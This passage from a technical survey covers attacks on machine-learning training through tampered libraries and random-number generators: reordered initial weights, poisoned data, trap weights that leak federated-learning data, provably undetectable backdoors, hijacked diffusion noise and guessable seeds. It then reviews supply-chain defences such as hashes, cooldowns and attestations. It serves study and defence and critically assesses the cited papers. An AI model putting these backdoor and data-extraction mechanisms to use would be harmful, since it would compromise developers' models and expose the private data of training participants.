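In the closest later experiment, *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used reordered weights to make poisoned data. They applied a version of soft knockout to their own copy of a network, generated images whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of the damaged copy, and added the images to the training data of a second network with ordinary initial weights. This attack leaves the victim's library untouched, but the attacker needs to know the network and be able to add to its training data.

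Each test added 200 images, all labelled with the same digit, to the 60,000 images of MNIST. For eight of the ten digits, accuracy was around 87% or a little lower at some point near the end of the five epochs, compared with about 96% for clean training. The effect did not always last. When the added images were labelled 9, accuracy recovered almost completely, and when they were labelled 6, it rose to about 94% or 95% in the final epoch.

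This is weak evidence that neurons died. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so a network that failed on only one digit would also lose about ten points. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not the accuracy for each digit or the number of inactive neurons. They also don't compare the result with the effect of 200 ordinary noisy images. Each result comes from one seed and one fully connected ReLU network, and they leave convolutional networks and leaky ReLU for future work.

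They also tried changing only the order of the training images. Placing 100 chosen images first lowered the final accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%. This drop is smaller than the 2% difference between seemingly identical runs in Grosse and colleagues' experiments.

### Normalization layers

For current designs, then, the answer has to come from reasoning about the mechanism. Batch normalization changes a neuron's sum x to

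y = γ · (x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε) + β

where E[x] and Var[x] are the mean and variance of that sum over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In PyTorch, γ starts at 1 and β at 0. In the attacked clothing classifier, this would move an upper neuron's average sum from about −15.8 to zero, so the neuron would be active for roughly half of the images and would receive a training signal from them.

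The attack would still leave a trace. The upper neurons have only negative weights, so their sums all depend mostly on how dark the image is. If the pixels vary independently, the sums of two such neurons have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, compared with nearly zero for ordinary random weights. The pixels of real images tend to vary together, which would raise the correlation. The network would start with many near-copies of the same neuron. This might slow its training, but the copies differ slightly and their gradients are not zero, so training can make them diverge.

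An attacker might find a way around normalization. *QBI* (2024) presents a different initialization attack and describes how to adapt it when batch normalization comes before the tampered layer. No comparable adaptation seems to exist for the reordering attack.

Transformers usually normalize the values within each example instead of across a batch. With the standard kind, layer normalization, the values x_j that enter the next layer initially add up to zero. If the weights w_j in a row have the mean w̄, the neuron's sum is

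Σ w_j · x_j = Σ (w_j − w̄) · x_j + w̄ · Σ x_j

and the last term disappears. The attack works by making w̄ strongly negative in the upper rows, so layer normalization removes precisely the part that does the damage. What remains is centred on zero, with about 60% of the usual standard deviation. Some language models use a simpler normalization that does not subtract the mean. Their values still have both signs, so an upper neuron would be active for about half of the inputs.

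A transformer's feed-forward block, the part most like the two attacked layers, also has no activation function after its second matrix, so its outputs would not be set to zero even if the crossing made them all negative.

### Residual connections

If a network has residual connections but no normalization, both the data and the training signal for earlier layers can bypass the silent layers. The silent layers still have zero gradients. They may recover if earlier layers change enough to alter their inputs, but until then the network behaves like a shallower one.

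That could suit the attacker, because even the complete attack, which stops all learning in a plain network, might leave a residual network that trains normally but ends up mediocre. However, most residual networks also have normalization, which would probably keep the layers alive.

A tampered library can still harm such networks by other means. The runtime extension built by Rahaman and colleagues interfered during training, lowering the accuracy of ResNet and VGG image classifiers by 0.10 to 2.88 percentage points, an average of 1.42. This drop is much smaller than in the MNIST experiments, so it is easier to mistake for chance.

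### Activation functions with no flat region

Many current networks use smoother functions than ReLU, which might seem to solve the problem. Much depends on the slope they have at −15.8, the average sum of an upper neuron in the attacked clothing classifier:

| Activation function | Formula | Slope at −15.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0.01 · z | 0.01 |
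| SiLU | z / (1 + e^(−z)) | About −0.000002 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | About −4 · 10^(−54) |

GELU, a common choice in transformers, is in practice as flat as ReLU this far below zero. Its gradient there is too small for the 32-bit format computers usually use for such values, so it would be rounded to zero. SiLU is only slightly better. If networks that use these functions resist the attack, the resistance comes mainly from the normalization that keeps the sums near zero.

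With leaky ReLU, by contrast, each silenced layer shrinks the gradients by a factor of 100, which would slow stochastic gradient descent badly. Adam rescales each gradient, so it would take steps of nearly the normal length as long as the gradients stayed well above the small constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero. A network with leaky ReLU and Adam would probably recover from the reordering, but nobody appears to have tested this prediction either.

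### Fine-tuning a downloaded network

Many developers now download a trained network and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) instead of starting from random weights. Loading the downloaded weights overwrites the initial ones, so any reordering disappears before training begins.

When a developer adapts an existing network, usually only a new last layer needs random weights, for instance to classify ten kinds of clothing instead of the original thousand kinds of objects. The attack needs two neighbouring layers, each followed by a ReLU, but the last layer is followed by softmax, which passes a training signal back whether the sums are positive or negative. Reordering this layer's weights would make some classes start with lower scores than others, but training would soon correct that.

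Developers also fine-tune by adding low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices that they train while leaving the original network unchanged. One matrix in each pair normally starts as all zeros, so reordering its entries has no effect.

The attacker could instead have the library reorder the weights after loading them. That would break a network that had worked a moment earlier, and the developer would notice as soon as they tested it.

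The reordering attack is therefore most plausible against people who train a plain ReLU network from scratch, on data scaled to between 0 and 1, for a task with no known benchmark. People still use such networks in teaching, in small devices and in research on new kinds of data. The companies that train the largest models from scratch are poor targets because their networks use normalization and they can compare each new run with many earlier ones.

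## Backdoors and data leaks through initial weights and random numbers

Reordering the initial weights only makes a network perform worse, and normalization layers would probably undo most of the damage. An attacker who replaces the weights, or controls the random numbers used to generate them, can sometimes steal training data or control what the finished model does.

### Weights that lead to poor generalization

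A network generalizes well if it is almost as accurate on new data as on its training data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) looked for initial weights that make ordinary training produce a network that generalizes badly. They made copies of every training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised the random labels, then used its weights as the initial weights for ordinary training with the correct labels.

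With plain stochastic gradient descent, ResNet18 reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images from both ordinary random weights and the bad ones. On new images, it reached 84.8% from the random weights but only 56.0% from the bad ones. On CIFAR-100, the drop in accuracy was as high as 40%. The second round of training moved the bad weights a distance of only about 0.2 relative to their overall size, compared with about 0.9 from a random start. The network learned the correct labels but kept most of its needlessly complicated solution.

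Common additions to training remove most or all of the effect. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, L2 regularization penalises large weights, and data augmentation randomly crops and flips the images:

| Training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from bad weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
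| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation and L2 regularization | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Liu and colleagues write that no single addition fully repairs the damage, but momentum comes very close in their results. Adam also averages past gradients, so it might help against these weights too, although they did not test it.

This attack would be awkward to use against a developer. The attacker needs the victim's training images, though not their labels, while the reordering attack needs no data. The attacker must also know the exact network and train it in advance, and the library would have to contain millions of finished weights. The victim would then see perfect accuracy on the training images and poor accuracy on new ones. This is the classic sign of overfitting, and the usual remedies, data augmentation and regularization, also undo the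 attack.

The experiment does show that a modern design is no guarantee against bad initial weights. ResNet18 has both batch normalization and residual connections.

### Weights that leak training data

In federated learning, many people or organisations train one network without pooling their data. A central server sends everyone the current weights. Each participant computes gradients on their own data and sends only those back, and the server averages them to update the network. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest server can recover exact training images from these gradients if it chooses the weights carefully.

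The leak comes from the chain rule. If a ReLU neuron in the first layer has a positive sum for an image x, the gradients for its weights w and its bias b satisfy

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂b · x

where L is the loss. The server receives both gradients, so it can divide one by the other and get x. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the bias gradient is 0.04. The weight gradients are then 0.008, 0.036 and 0.020, and dividing each by 0.04 gives back the pixels.

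With a batch of 100 images, the gradients are averages, so most neurons reveal only a blend of several images. However, an image contributes nothing to a neuron's gradient if the neuron outputs zero for it. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the server can recover that image perfectly. This sometimes happens by chance with ordinary random weights.

Trap weights make it more likely that a neuron responds to only a few images. In each neuron, a random half of the weights get negative values. The other half get the same values with the sign reversed, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1 and shuffled. The negative weights then slightly outweigh the positive ones, so most images produce a negative sum and only an unusual image activates the neuron. Because the arrangement is random, different neurons respond to different images. Like the reordering attack, this method relies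 on inputs that are never negative, but it keeps the sums close enough to zero that a few images still activate the neuron.

Boenisch and colleagues used trap weights in a layer of 1,000 neurons to recover 45.7% of the images in batches of 100 from ImageNet, a set of photographs. Ordinary random weights gave 21.8%. Of the neurons that responded to any image, 51.4% responded to only one, compared with 4.4% for random weights. Recovering more than half of the images, as claimed in the abstract, required a larger layer. With 3,000 neurons, the share was 57.9%. For film reviews in batches of 100, trap weights raised the share recovered from about 25% to 65%.

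The factor s must be set precisely. On ImageNet the best value was 0.99, while 0.98 and 0.995 each recovered only about 5% of the images. The server can find a good value with one batch of similar data. The value that suited CIFAR-10 was also the best for CIFAR-100.

Averaging is a strong defence if it happens before the server sees the gradients. On MNIST, averaging over 20 batches of 100 images cut the share of images recovered from 54% to 2%. In the standard arrangement, though, the server does the averaging itself and can extract the images beforehand.

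For ImageNet, a histogram of trap weights looks almost the same as one of ordinary weights. A participant who knew what to look for could still find them, because every positive weight for a neuron is an exact scaled copy of a negative one.

Trap weights are useful to someone who both sets the weights and receives the gradients, as a federated learning server does. A developer who trains a network alone sends no gradients to anyone, so a tampered library would have to send them out secretly, and it could just as easily send the images.

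### Backdoors in random features

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well in all the bank's tests. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

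The researchers define two levels of secrecy for such a backdoor. It is black-box undetectable if someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find an input on which the backdoored and honest versions differ. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two versions apart, even with all the weights and the training data. A method is efficient if its computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

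One of their methods adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any model, but this backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access. The white-box method is closer to an attack through a library, because the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A library that supplies a developer's random numbers could do the same.

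The white-box proofs cover two simple kinds of model. In a random Fourier feature model, the computer calculates many random cosine waves of the input and trains only the layer that combines them. The other kind has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random weights, and its final answer depends on whether their combined output passes a threshold. The honest and the tampered library draw each neuron's weights g from slightly different distributions:

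honest: g ~ N(0, I)

tampered: g ~ N(0, I + θ · ννᵀ)

Here N is the normal distribution, I means independent weights with variance 1, and ν is a secret vector of length 1 whose entries are mostly zero. The number θ sets how much extra variance the weights have in the direction of ν.

For an input x, the variance of the neurons' sums is ‖x‖² in the untampered layer and ‖x‖² + θ · (ν · x)² in the tampered one. An ordinary input has little overlap with ν, so the extra term is small. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input. The sums then vary much more, which raises the average ReLU output and may push it past the model's threshold, changing the model's answer.

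A test for this backdoor must find a sparse direction hidden in heavy noise, a problem called sparse principal component analysis. The proof assumes that a related problem is hard, that of finding a hidden group of points in a random network that are all connected to each other. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Some encryption systems rely on similar assumptions. If these assumptions hold, plotting the initial weights would not reveal these backdoors, although it does reveal a reordered matrix.

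However, the key is useful only if its owner can do more than people without it. Even without a backdoor, an attacker can often fool an ordinary classifier by making small changes to the input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper does not compare attacks made with the key to attacks made without it. They report that for the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner.

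Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it:

- The client can supply the random numbers and have the trainer prove that it used them. The trainer could instead prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they don't suit a client who also relies on the trainer's expertise.
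- The client can train the finished model a little further. The signature-based backdoor can survive this, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoors in the random numbers can.
- The client can add random noise to every input before classifying it. This works only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Later work has pursued the same idea. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

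### A backdoor in a frozen first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extend this approach to deep networks and prove a stronger kind of secrecy. Their networks have the form

F(x) = g(A · x)

where A is a matrix of random weights that training never changes and g stands for all the later layers. The matrix has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so it compresses n inputs into m numbers. The backdoor is a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, chosen together with A so that A · z is almost zero. For any input x,

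A · (x + z) = A · x + A · z ≈ A · x

so the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The usual kind of backdoor changes a model's answer with a small change to the input. Here the attacker changes every entry of the input and the output hardly moves. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections in a sensitive system.

The tampered generator draws z at random, then draws each row of A from the normal distribution on the condition that its product with z is tiny. This is equivalent to drawing an ordinary row and correcting it slightly. For example, if the row is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.9) and z is (1, −1, −1, 1), their product is 2.3. Subtracting 2.3/4 = 0.575 times z from the row gives (−0.075, −0.625, 0.875, 0.325), whose product with z is zero. The correction is large here because there are only four inputs; with 784,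 it typically changes each weight by less than 4% of the weights' standard deviation.

The main theorem concerns any efficient training algorithm that produces networks of the permitted kind. It states that another efficient algorithm exists that produces a network together with a secret z. If M is the honest network and M′ the tampered one, then

d(M, M′) = Õ(√(m/n))

strength of z ≥ Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(n · m) · β))

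The tildes mean that the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The distance d is the total variation distance, so a tester who is shown an honest or a tampered network with equal probability can guess which it is with a probability of at most ½ + d/2. This limit holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, whereas the secrecy proved in 2022 holds only against efficient tests.

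The strength is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient algorithm can achieve without the secret z, divided by the largest gap that the attacker can get with z. A strength above 1 means that z gives the attacker an advantage. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The strength grows exponentially with the compression n/m, but this part of the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

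The theorem has three constraints:

1. The first layer is a compressing matrix of independent, normally distributed weights, and it stays frozen throughout training.
2. The later layers are bi-Lipschitz. This means that for two numbers α > 0 and β′, they turn any distance D between two inputs into a distance between α · D and β′ · D. The β in the theorem is β′/α.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

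Most deployed networks fail at least one of the first two conditions. Developers normally train the first layer along with the rest, which changes each row and gradually spoils the cancellation. Image networks tend to start with small convolutional filters, and language models with a trained table of vectors, rather than a fully connected layer. Even in a fully connected network, PyTorch draws the weights from a uniform distribution by default, though Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their result extends beyond normal distributions.

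The second constraint rules out ReLU, which erases the distance between negative numbers, but allows leaky ReLU. It also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. This excludes most classifiers, because they reduce hundreds of values to a few class scores.

The lower limit α is needed only to prove that others cannot find similar pairs. If the first layer of a ReLU classifier were tampered with and frozen, x and x + z would still give nearly equal outputs, and the tampering would be just as hard to detect. But the secret might give the attacker little advantage, because later layers that discard information create many such pairs that anyone might find.

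#### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

The researchers built a small example for Fashion-MNIST with a frozen first layer of 256 neurons and 784 inputs. To satisfy the second constraint, they trained the network to describe each image as a list of numbers rather than to classify it. A simple classifier using these descriptions was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Before adding an enlarged version of z to the images, they made the images greyer to keep every pixel in range, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. The network's description of an ankle boot was much closer to its description of the altered version than to its description of another ankle boot.

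The demonstration shows that the backdoor works, but the theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. The compression n/m is about 3, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, while √(n · m) is 448. Ignoring the unstated constants, the guaranteed strength is the ratio of these two values, about 0.02, which is below the threshold of 1. With 784 inputs, the first layer would need fewer than roughly 100 neurons to exceed that threshold.

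The secrecy is also imperfect at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an efficient test can do slightly better than guessing by adding up the squares of all the weights in A. Tampering removes almost all of each row's variation in the direction of z, so it lowers this total by about m on average. The standard deviation of the total is √(2mn). In the demonstration, the average drop is 256 and the standard deviation is 634, so the test would be right about 58% of the time, which is far too unreliable to accuse anyone of tampering.

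In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 neurons, the researchers used three algorithms to search for a vector that would work as well as z. Without the secret, the best results were hundreds of millions of times larger than A · z. However, the researchers had made A · z so small that the proof of secrecy no longer applies. An untampered matrix of that shape would almost never have such a z, so a tester with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they have not proved this.

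#### What a tampered library would need

In the theorem, honest and tampered training differ only in how the computer draws the first layer's random numbers, which is exactly the part a library controls. The attacker doesn't need the training data or the labels.

The proof covers the finished network but not the code that produced it. Someone who read the tampered library would see that it draws the first layer in an unusual way. If the library contained a fixed z, the reader would also learn the secret. If it drew a new z for every network, it would have to get each z to the attacker, which might create network traffic. A company that trains models for others on its own computers has neither problem, and the researchers had this kind of attacker in mind.

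They also suggest an honest use, in which a developer plants a z in their own network and later reveals it to prove who trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by comparing the network's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros.

### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, give up the proof to get a method that works on common model designs. They tested it on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, using CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets.

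After training, their attacker chooses a source class and a target class, such as ships and trucks. A simple classifier finds the direction that best separates the two classes in the values just before the output. The attacker keeps only the largest entries of this direction and makes the weights vary more along it, much as the tampered ReLU layer varies more along ν. An optimizer then searches for a faint pattern that moves an image of a ship in this direction.

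Across 16 pairs of classes, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen label for 85% to 100% of the source images, averaging about 93%. But the same patterns also worked on the untampered models about 53% of the time on average, so the changed weights account for only part of the success. The increase from tampering varied widely. The success rate rose from 33% to 93% for ships and trucks in ResNet18, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair in the Vision Transformer.

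Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of normal accuracy as negligible, which is true of most of the Vision Transformer results. ResNet18's accuracy fell further, from 94% to 89% in one CIFAR-10 test and from 93% to 84% in one medical test. A client who knew what accuracy to expect could notice these drops.

The backdoor survived pruning (removing little-used parts of the network), limits on the size of the weights, added noise and a few epochs of further training, though some of these weakened it considerably. In one case, limiting the weights cut the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%. Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches for hidden triggers, found none of the backdoors.

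It is unproven whether anyone could detect the changed weights. The 2022 proof compares tampered weights with random ones, but nobody has an exact description of normal trained weights. The secret direction here is also not random, so an examiner could estimate it from the two classes.

This method needs no frozen layer and allows ordinary activation functions, but the attacker needs sample images and access to the weights after training. A tampered library could in principle change the weights when the developer saves the model, but controlling the initial weights would not be enough.

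### How libraries choose their seeds

An attacker may also target the pseudorandom number generator itself. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi surveyed where machine-learning libraries get the seed if the developer does not set one:

| Library | Default source of the seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's random source, or the system clock on some Windows machines |
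| TensorFlow | The operating system's random source |
| NumPy | The operating system's random source |
| JAX | None, so the user must supply a seed |
| Keras | A fixed text string |
| TensorFlow's own version of Keras | A random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| TensorFlow Privacy, for noise added by a central server | The system clock |

(The paper is inconsistent about PyTorch. Its text limits the use of the clock to 32-bit Windows, while its summary table lists it for Windows in general.)

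Anyone who knows the seed and the program can recompute the initial weights, the order of the batches and the dropout masks. This does little harm in ordinary training, but it matters much more when secrecy depends on the random numbers.

Prabhu and colleagues divide attacks on randomness by their target:

- An attacker who targets the source of the seed can predict or choose the seed. This can harm a model's performance or fairness, or break its privacy protection.
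- An attacker who targets a dependency can also replace the generator. This makes it possible to plant backdoors or fake evidence that a model is robust.
- An attacker who targets the framework can additionally change higher-level functions, such as the one that arranges the initial weights. This gives the most control but is less covert.

The attack by Grosse and colleagues targets the framework in this scheme.

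### A seed with 23 bits

The paper's example of a guessable seed requires no tampering. TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, can protect participants with differential privacy. The server adds random noise to the combined update so that the result reveals little about any one person's data. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the library takes the seed for this noise from the server's clock and increases it by a fixed rule in each round.

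A malicious participant receives the noisy updates and can estimate when the server started. If the estimate is accurate to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, only 10 million seeds are possible, which is about 23 bits of uncertainty. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take ten seconds, while trying every possible value of a random 64-bit seed would take more than half a million years.

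Once the participant has the right seed, they can generate the same noise and subtract it. This gives them almost noise-free combined gradients, from which they can try to reconstruct other people's training data. Averaging still gives some protection, as the MNIST experiment with trap weights showed, but differential privacy is no longer guaranteed.

The usual remedy is a cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed from a large range. Nobody can efficiently distinguish the output of such a generator from true randomness. Of the privacy libraries in the survey, only Opacus and Diffprivlib offered secure randomness. Opacus, which works with PyTorch, left this option off by default because it is slower, and relied for it on a component that had not been updated since 2021.

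### False certificates of robustness

Randomised smoothing is a way to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the input, lets the model classify them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies agree, the certificate covers any change up to a distance of

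R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. In practice, the developer uses a cautious estimate of p.

The certificate is valid only if the noise has the assumed distribution. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya et al., 2023) presents attacks in which someone tampers with the random number generator or substitutes a different noise distribution.

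Suppose an input lies 0.5 from a straight boundary between two classes, and σ is 0.5. About 84% of the noisy copies stay on the right side, and the formula gives the correct distance, 0.5. If a tampered library secretly halves the noise, about 97.7% of the copies stay on the right side. The developer still uses σ = 0.5 in the formula and gets a distance of 1, twice the true value.

The model is unchanged, and its accuracy does not reveal the problem. Dahiya and colleagues found that their tampered generator still passed the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, at the default settings. Those tests check for patterns in a stream of zeros and ones. They do not check whether a library turns the stream into the right normal distribution, so even a perfect result would not rule out the halved noise in the example.

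### Fixed noise in image generators

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which create pictures from text. These models start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. With a common sampling method, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the picture. A malicious package can therefore replace the function that draws the noise with one that always returns the attacker's chosen values, without changing the model file.

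The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion. If the victim used the prompt that the attacker expected, the model produced a pixel-for-pixel copy of the attacker's picture every time, because the same noise and prompt always give the same picture in these models. Fixing the seed also produced exact copies with a sampling method that adds fresh noise at every step.

With any other prompt, the attacker had much less control. At the usual setting for how closely the model follows the prompt, similarity to the attacker's picture was 0.22 with the attack and 0.11 without it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The abstract's claim that the attack works independently of the prompt is therefore misleading.

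You et al. also call the attack inherently undetectable because it changes neither the model nor the prompt. But a user who entered the same prompt twice would get identical pictures, which is easy to notice. An examiner could also find the replaced function in the running program.

Their defence is a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects. In the tests, it reduced the similarity to normal levels. Much of this protection probably comes from passing the noise directly to the model, which bypasses the replaced function. Random numbers from the operating system could be passed in the same way, and the researchers list them as a cheaper alternative. Neither source would stop malicious code in the same program from changing the noise on its way to the model or replacing the finished picture.

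## Checks on libraries and on initial weights

According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip does not check by default whether a library has been tampered with on the server. It compares each download with a hash supplied by PyPI, but this only catches accidental damage, because someone able to replace the file on the server could probably replace the hash too.

### Fixed versions and hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, the algorithm pip recommends, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can list the exact version and hash of every library in a lock file kept on their own machine. In hash-checking mode, pip then rejects any download whose hash does not match.

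If the list contains even one hash, pip by default requires hashes for every library and every dependency, because an attacker could otherwise get in through a package without one. For PyTorch, the list has to cover the 14 direct dependencies and everything they need, with a separate hash for each platform the team uses. MLflow's *Secure Installs*, a guide for users of that machine-learning tool, shows how to generate the list automatically. pip 26.1 can also install from pylock.toml, a standard lock-file format, though this feature is still experimental. InfoQ (2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison generated a 519-line lock file for two of his own programs and installed them from it.

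A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer recorded. If the developer updates the list of hashes while a malicious release is available, the list will include the malicious file's hash and pip will accept that file. *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, points out that the malicious LiteLLM files of March 2026 had valid hashes.

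Pinning a version without a hash still gives some protection. PyPI stopped letting people reuse file names in January 2015 (Stufft, *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, 2015), so an attacker with a stolen account cannot replace a file in an existing release. The attacker could still add a file to an old release, such as a wheel for a platform that had none, and pip might then choose it on those machines. PyPI narrowed this gap in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). It knew of no attack that had used the gap. Some projects had added files to old releases to support new versions of Python, but of the top 15,000 packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

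There seems to be no good count of how many developers use hashes. An undated survey in pip's documentation asked 164 people whether they audit the code of packages before installing them. Twelve said always or frequently, and 134 said rarely or never. Some, including a nuclear physicist, assumed that pip already checked hashes for them. Of those who had tried hash-checking, one found the error messages "too annoying and loud" and another found it tiresome to list the hashes of all the dependencies.

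### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore a release until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that somebody else finds any malware first. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. Even a short wait seems likely to help, since PyPI handled 66% of malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). However, someone has to notice the malware and report it first. A one-day wait would have blocked all the compromised packages in the earlier table except torchtriton, which was available for up to five days. People who install nightly builds are unlikely to want a waiting period, since they have chosen the newest code.

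pip has supported a fixed cut-off date since version 26.0, released in January 2026, and a rolling period such as seven days since version 26.1. The installers uv and Poetry have similar settings. Conda, another popular installer among machine-learning developers, does not, though the compatible tool Mamba added a cut-off in August 2026. In all of these tools, the developer has to turn the setting on.

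Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits at least three days by default before suggesting a new release, but suggests security fixes immediately, according to SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security*. Few projects set a waiting period when they had to choose it for themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a waiting period, usually of seven days. The rate for pip dependencies was 13.6%. Of the 75 projects that adopted a waiting period purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automated checker. None of the 135 had abandoned it entirely.

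The new default affects only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer who types an install command still gets the newest release unless they have also configured pip.

The main drawback of a waiting period is that it can delay security fixes. *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns* (2026) recommends handling these fixes deliberately instead of relying on automatic upgrades. For PyTorch, which has a new release every two months, waiting a week for ordinary updates has very little downside.

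Waiting to install a new release is probably less effective against sabotage than against theft. It works only if somebody finds the problem during the wait, and a release that only reordered initial weights would show none of the signs that exposed most of the recent malware. Such a release could easily go undetected through a seven-day wait.

### Signed provenance

An attestation on PyPI is a signed statement about where a file came from. Suppose a project builds its releases with GitHub Actions. GitHub gives the build a short-lived identity token naming the repository and the workflow (the automated procedure that ran). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary signing key. The build signs the file and can then discard the key, so the project has no permanent signing key for anyone to steal. A public log records the signature.

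A developer can use a file's attestation to confirm that the file came from a particular repository and that nobody has modified it since the build. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that an attestation identifies a package's origin "but not whether you should trust it". A malicious maintainer can sign malware as easily as any other release.

Attestations are becoming more common. When PyPI introduced them in 2024, just over 5% of the top 360 projects published them, according to Sigstore. In 2025, 17% of all uploads had one. PyTorch 2.15.0 has none, so a developer cannot check the most important file in the example this way. ONNX, a library for exchanging models between machine-learning frameworks, does publish them, but its users have to install a separate program to verify them. PEP 740, the Python Enhancement Proposal that sets the standard for attestations, makes no recommendation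 on whether installers such as pip should verify them, and pip's guide to secure installation relies on hashes instead.

A lock file can make attestations more useful. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that pylock.toml can record the publisher of each file. If a library's earlier releases all had attestations from one GitHub workflow, and the next release has no attestation or one from somewhere else, a developer reviewing changes to the lock file can stop and investigate. This would expose a release that an attacker uploaded directly with a stolen token.

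A poisoned build is harder to detect because the project's own system signs the malware. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind a set of security levels for software builds, analyses such a case from the May 2026 campaign. The attacker submitted a code change to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's access. That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used. During the release, the attacker's code took the identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Their attestations named the correct repository and workflow, so a developer who checked for the expected publisher would still have accepted them.

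npm's attestations meet SLSA's Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and sign a record of it. Level 3 also requires that no build can tamper with another's cache or reach the signing key. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. Simple monitoring could also have shortened it, because both runs that published malware ended with the status "failure". Even Level 3 guarantees only that the build system faithfully turned the given source code into a package. If an attacker has changed the source or the build instructions, the system will still build and sign the malware.

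A more demanding check is for someone else to build the library from its public source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical file, any difference between the independent build and the original is a reason for suspicion. If it isn't, the developer can install the independent build instead of the original. Building PyTorch takes at least half an hour of computing, which a company could reasonably do once for each release. This check would expose or avoid files added during the original build, such as those in the October 2026 LiteLLM release, but not malicious code in the source itself.

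### Checks on the developer's machine

None of these checks will detect a change made to a library after it is installed. Malware that arrives through a web page can modify a genuine copy of PyTorch weeks after pip verified it.

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach. A developer can train in a container or virtual machine that has the training data but no passwords and no internet access. This is a good defence against theft, but it does not help much against a tampered initialization, because the library needs access to the network's weights to train it.

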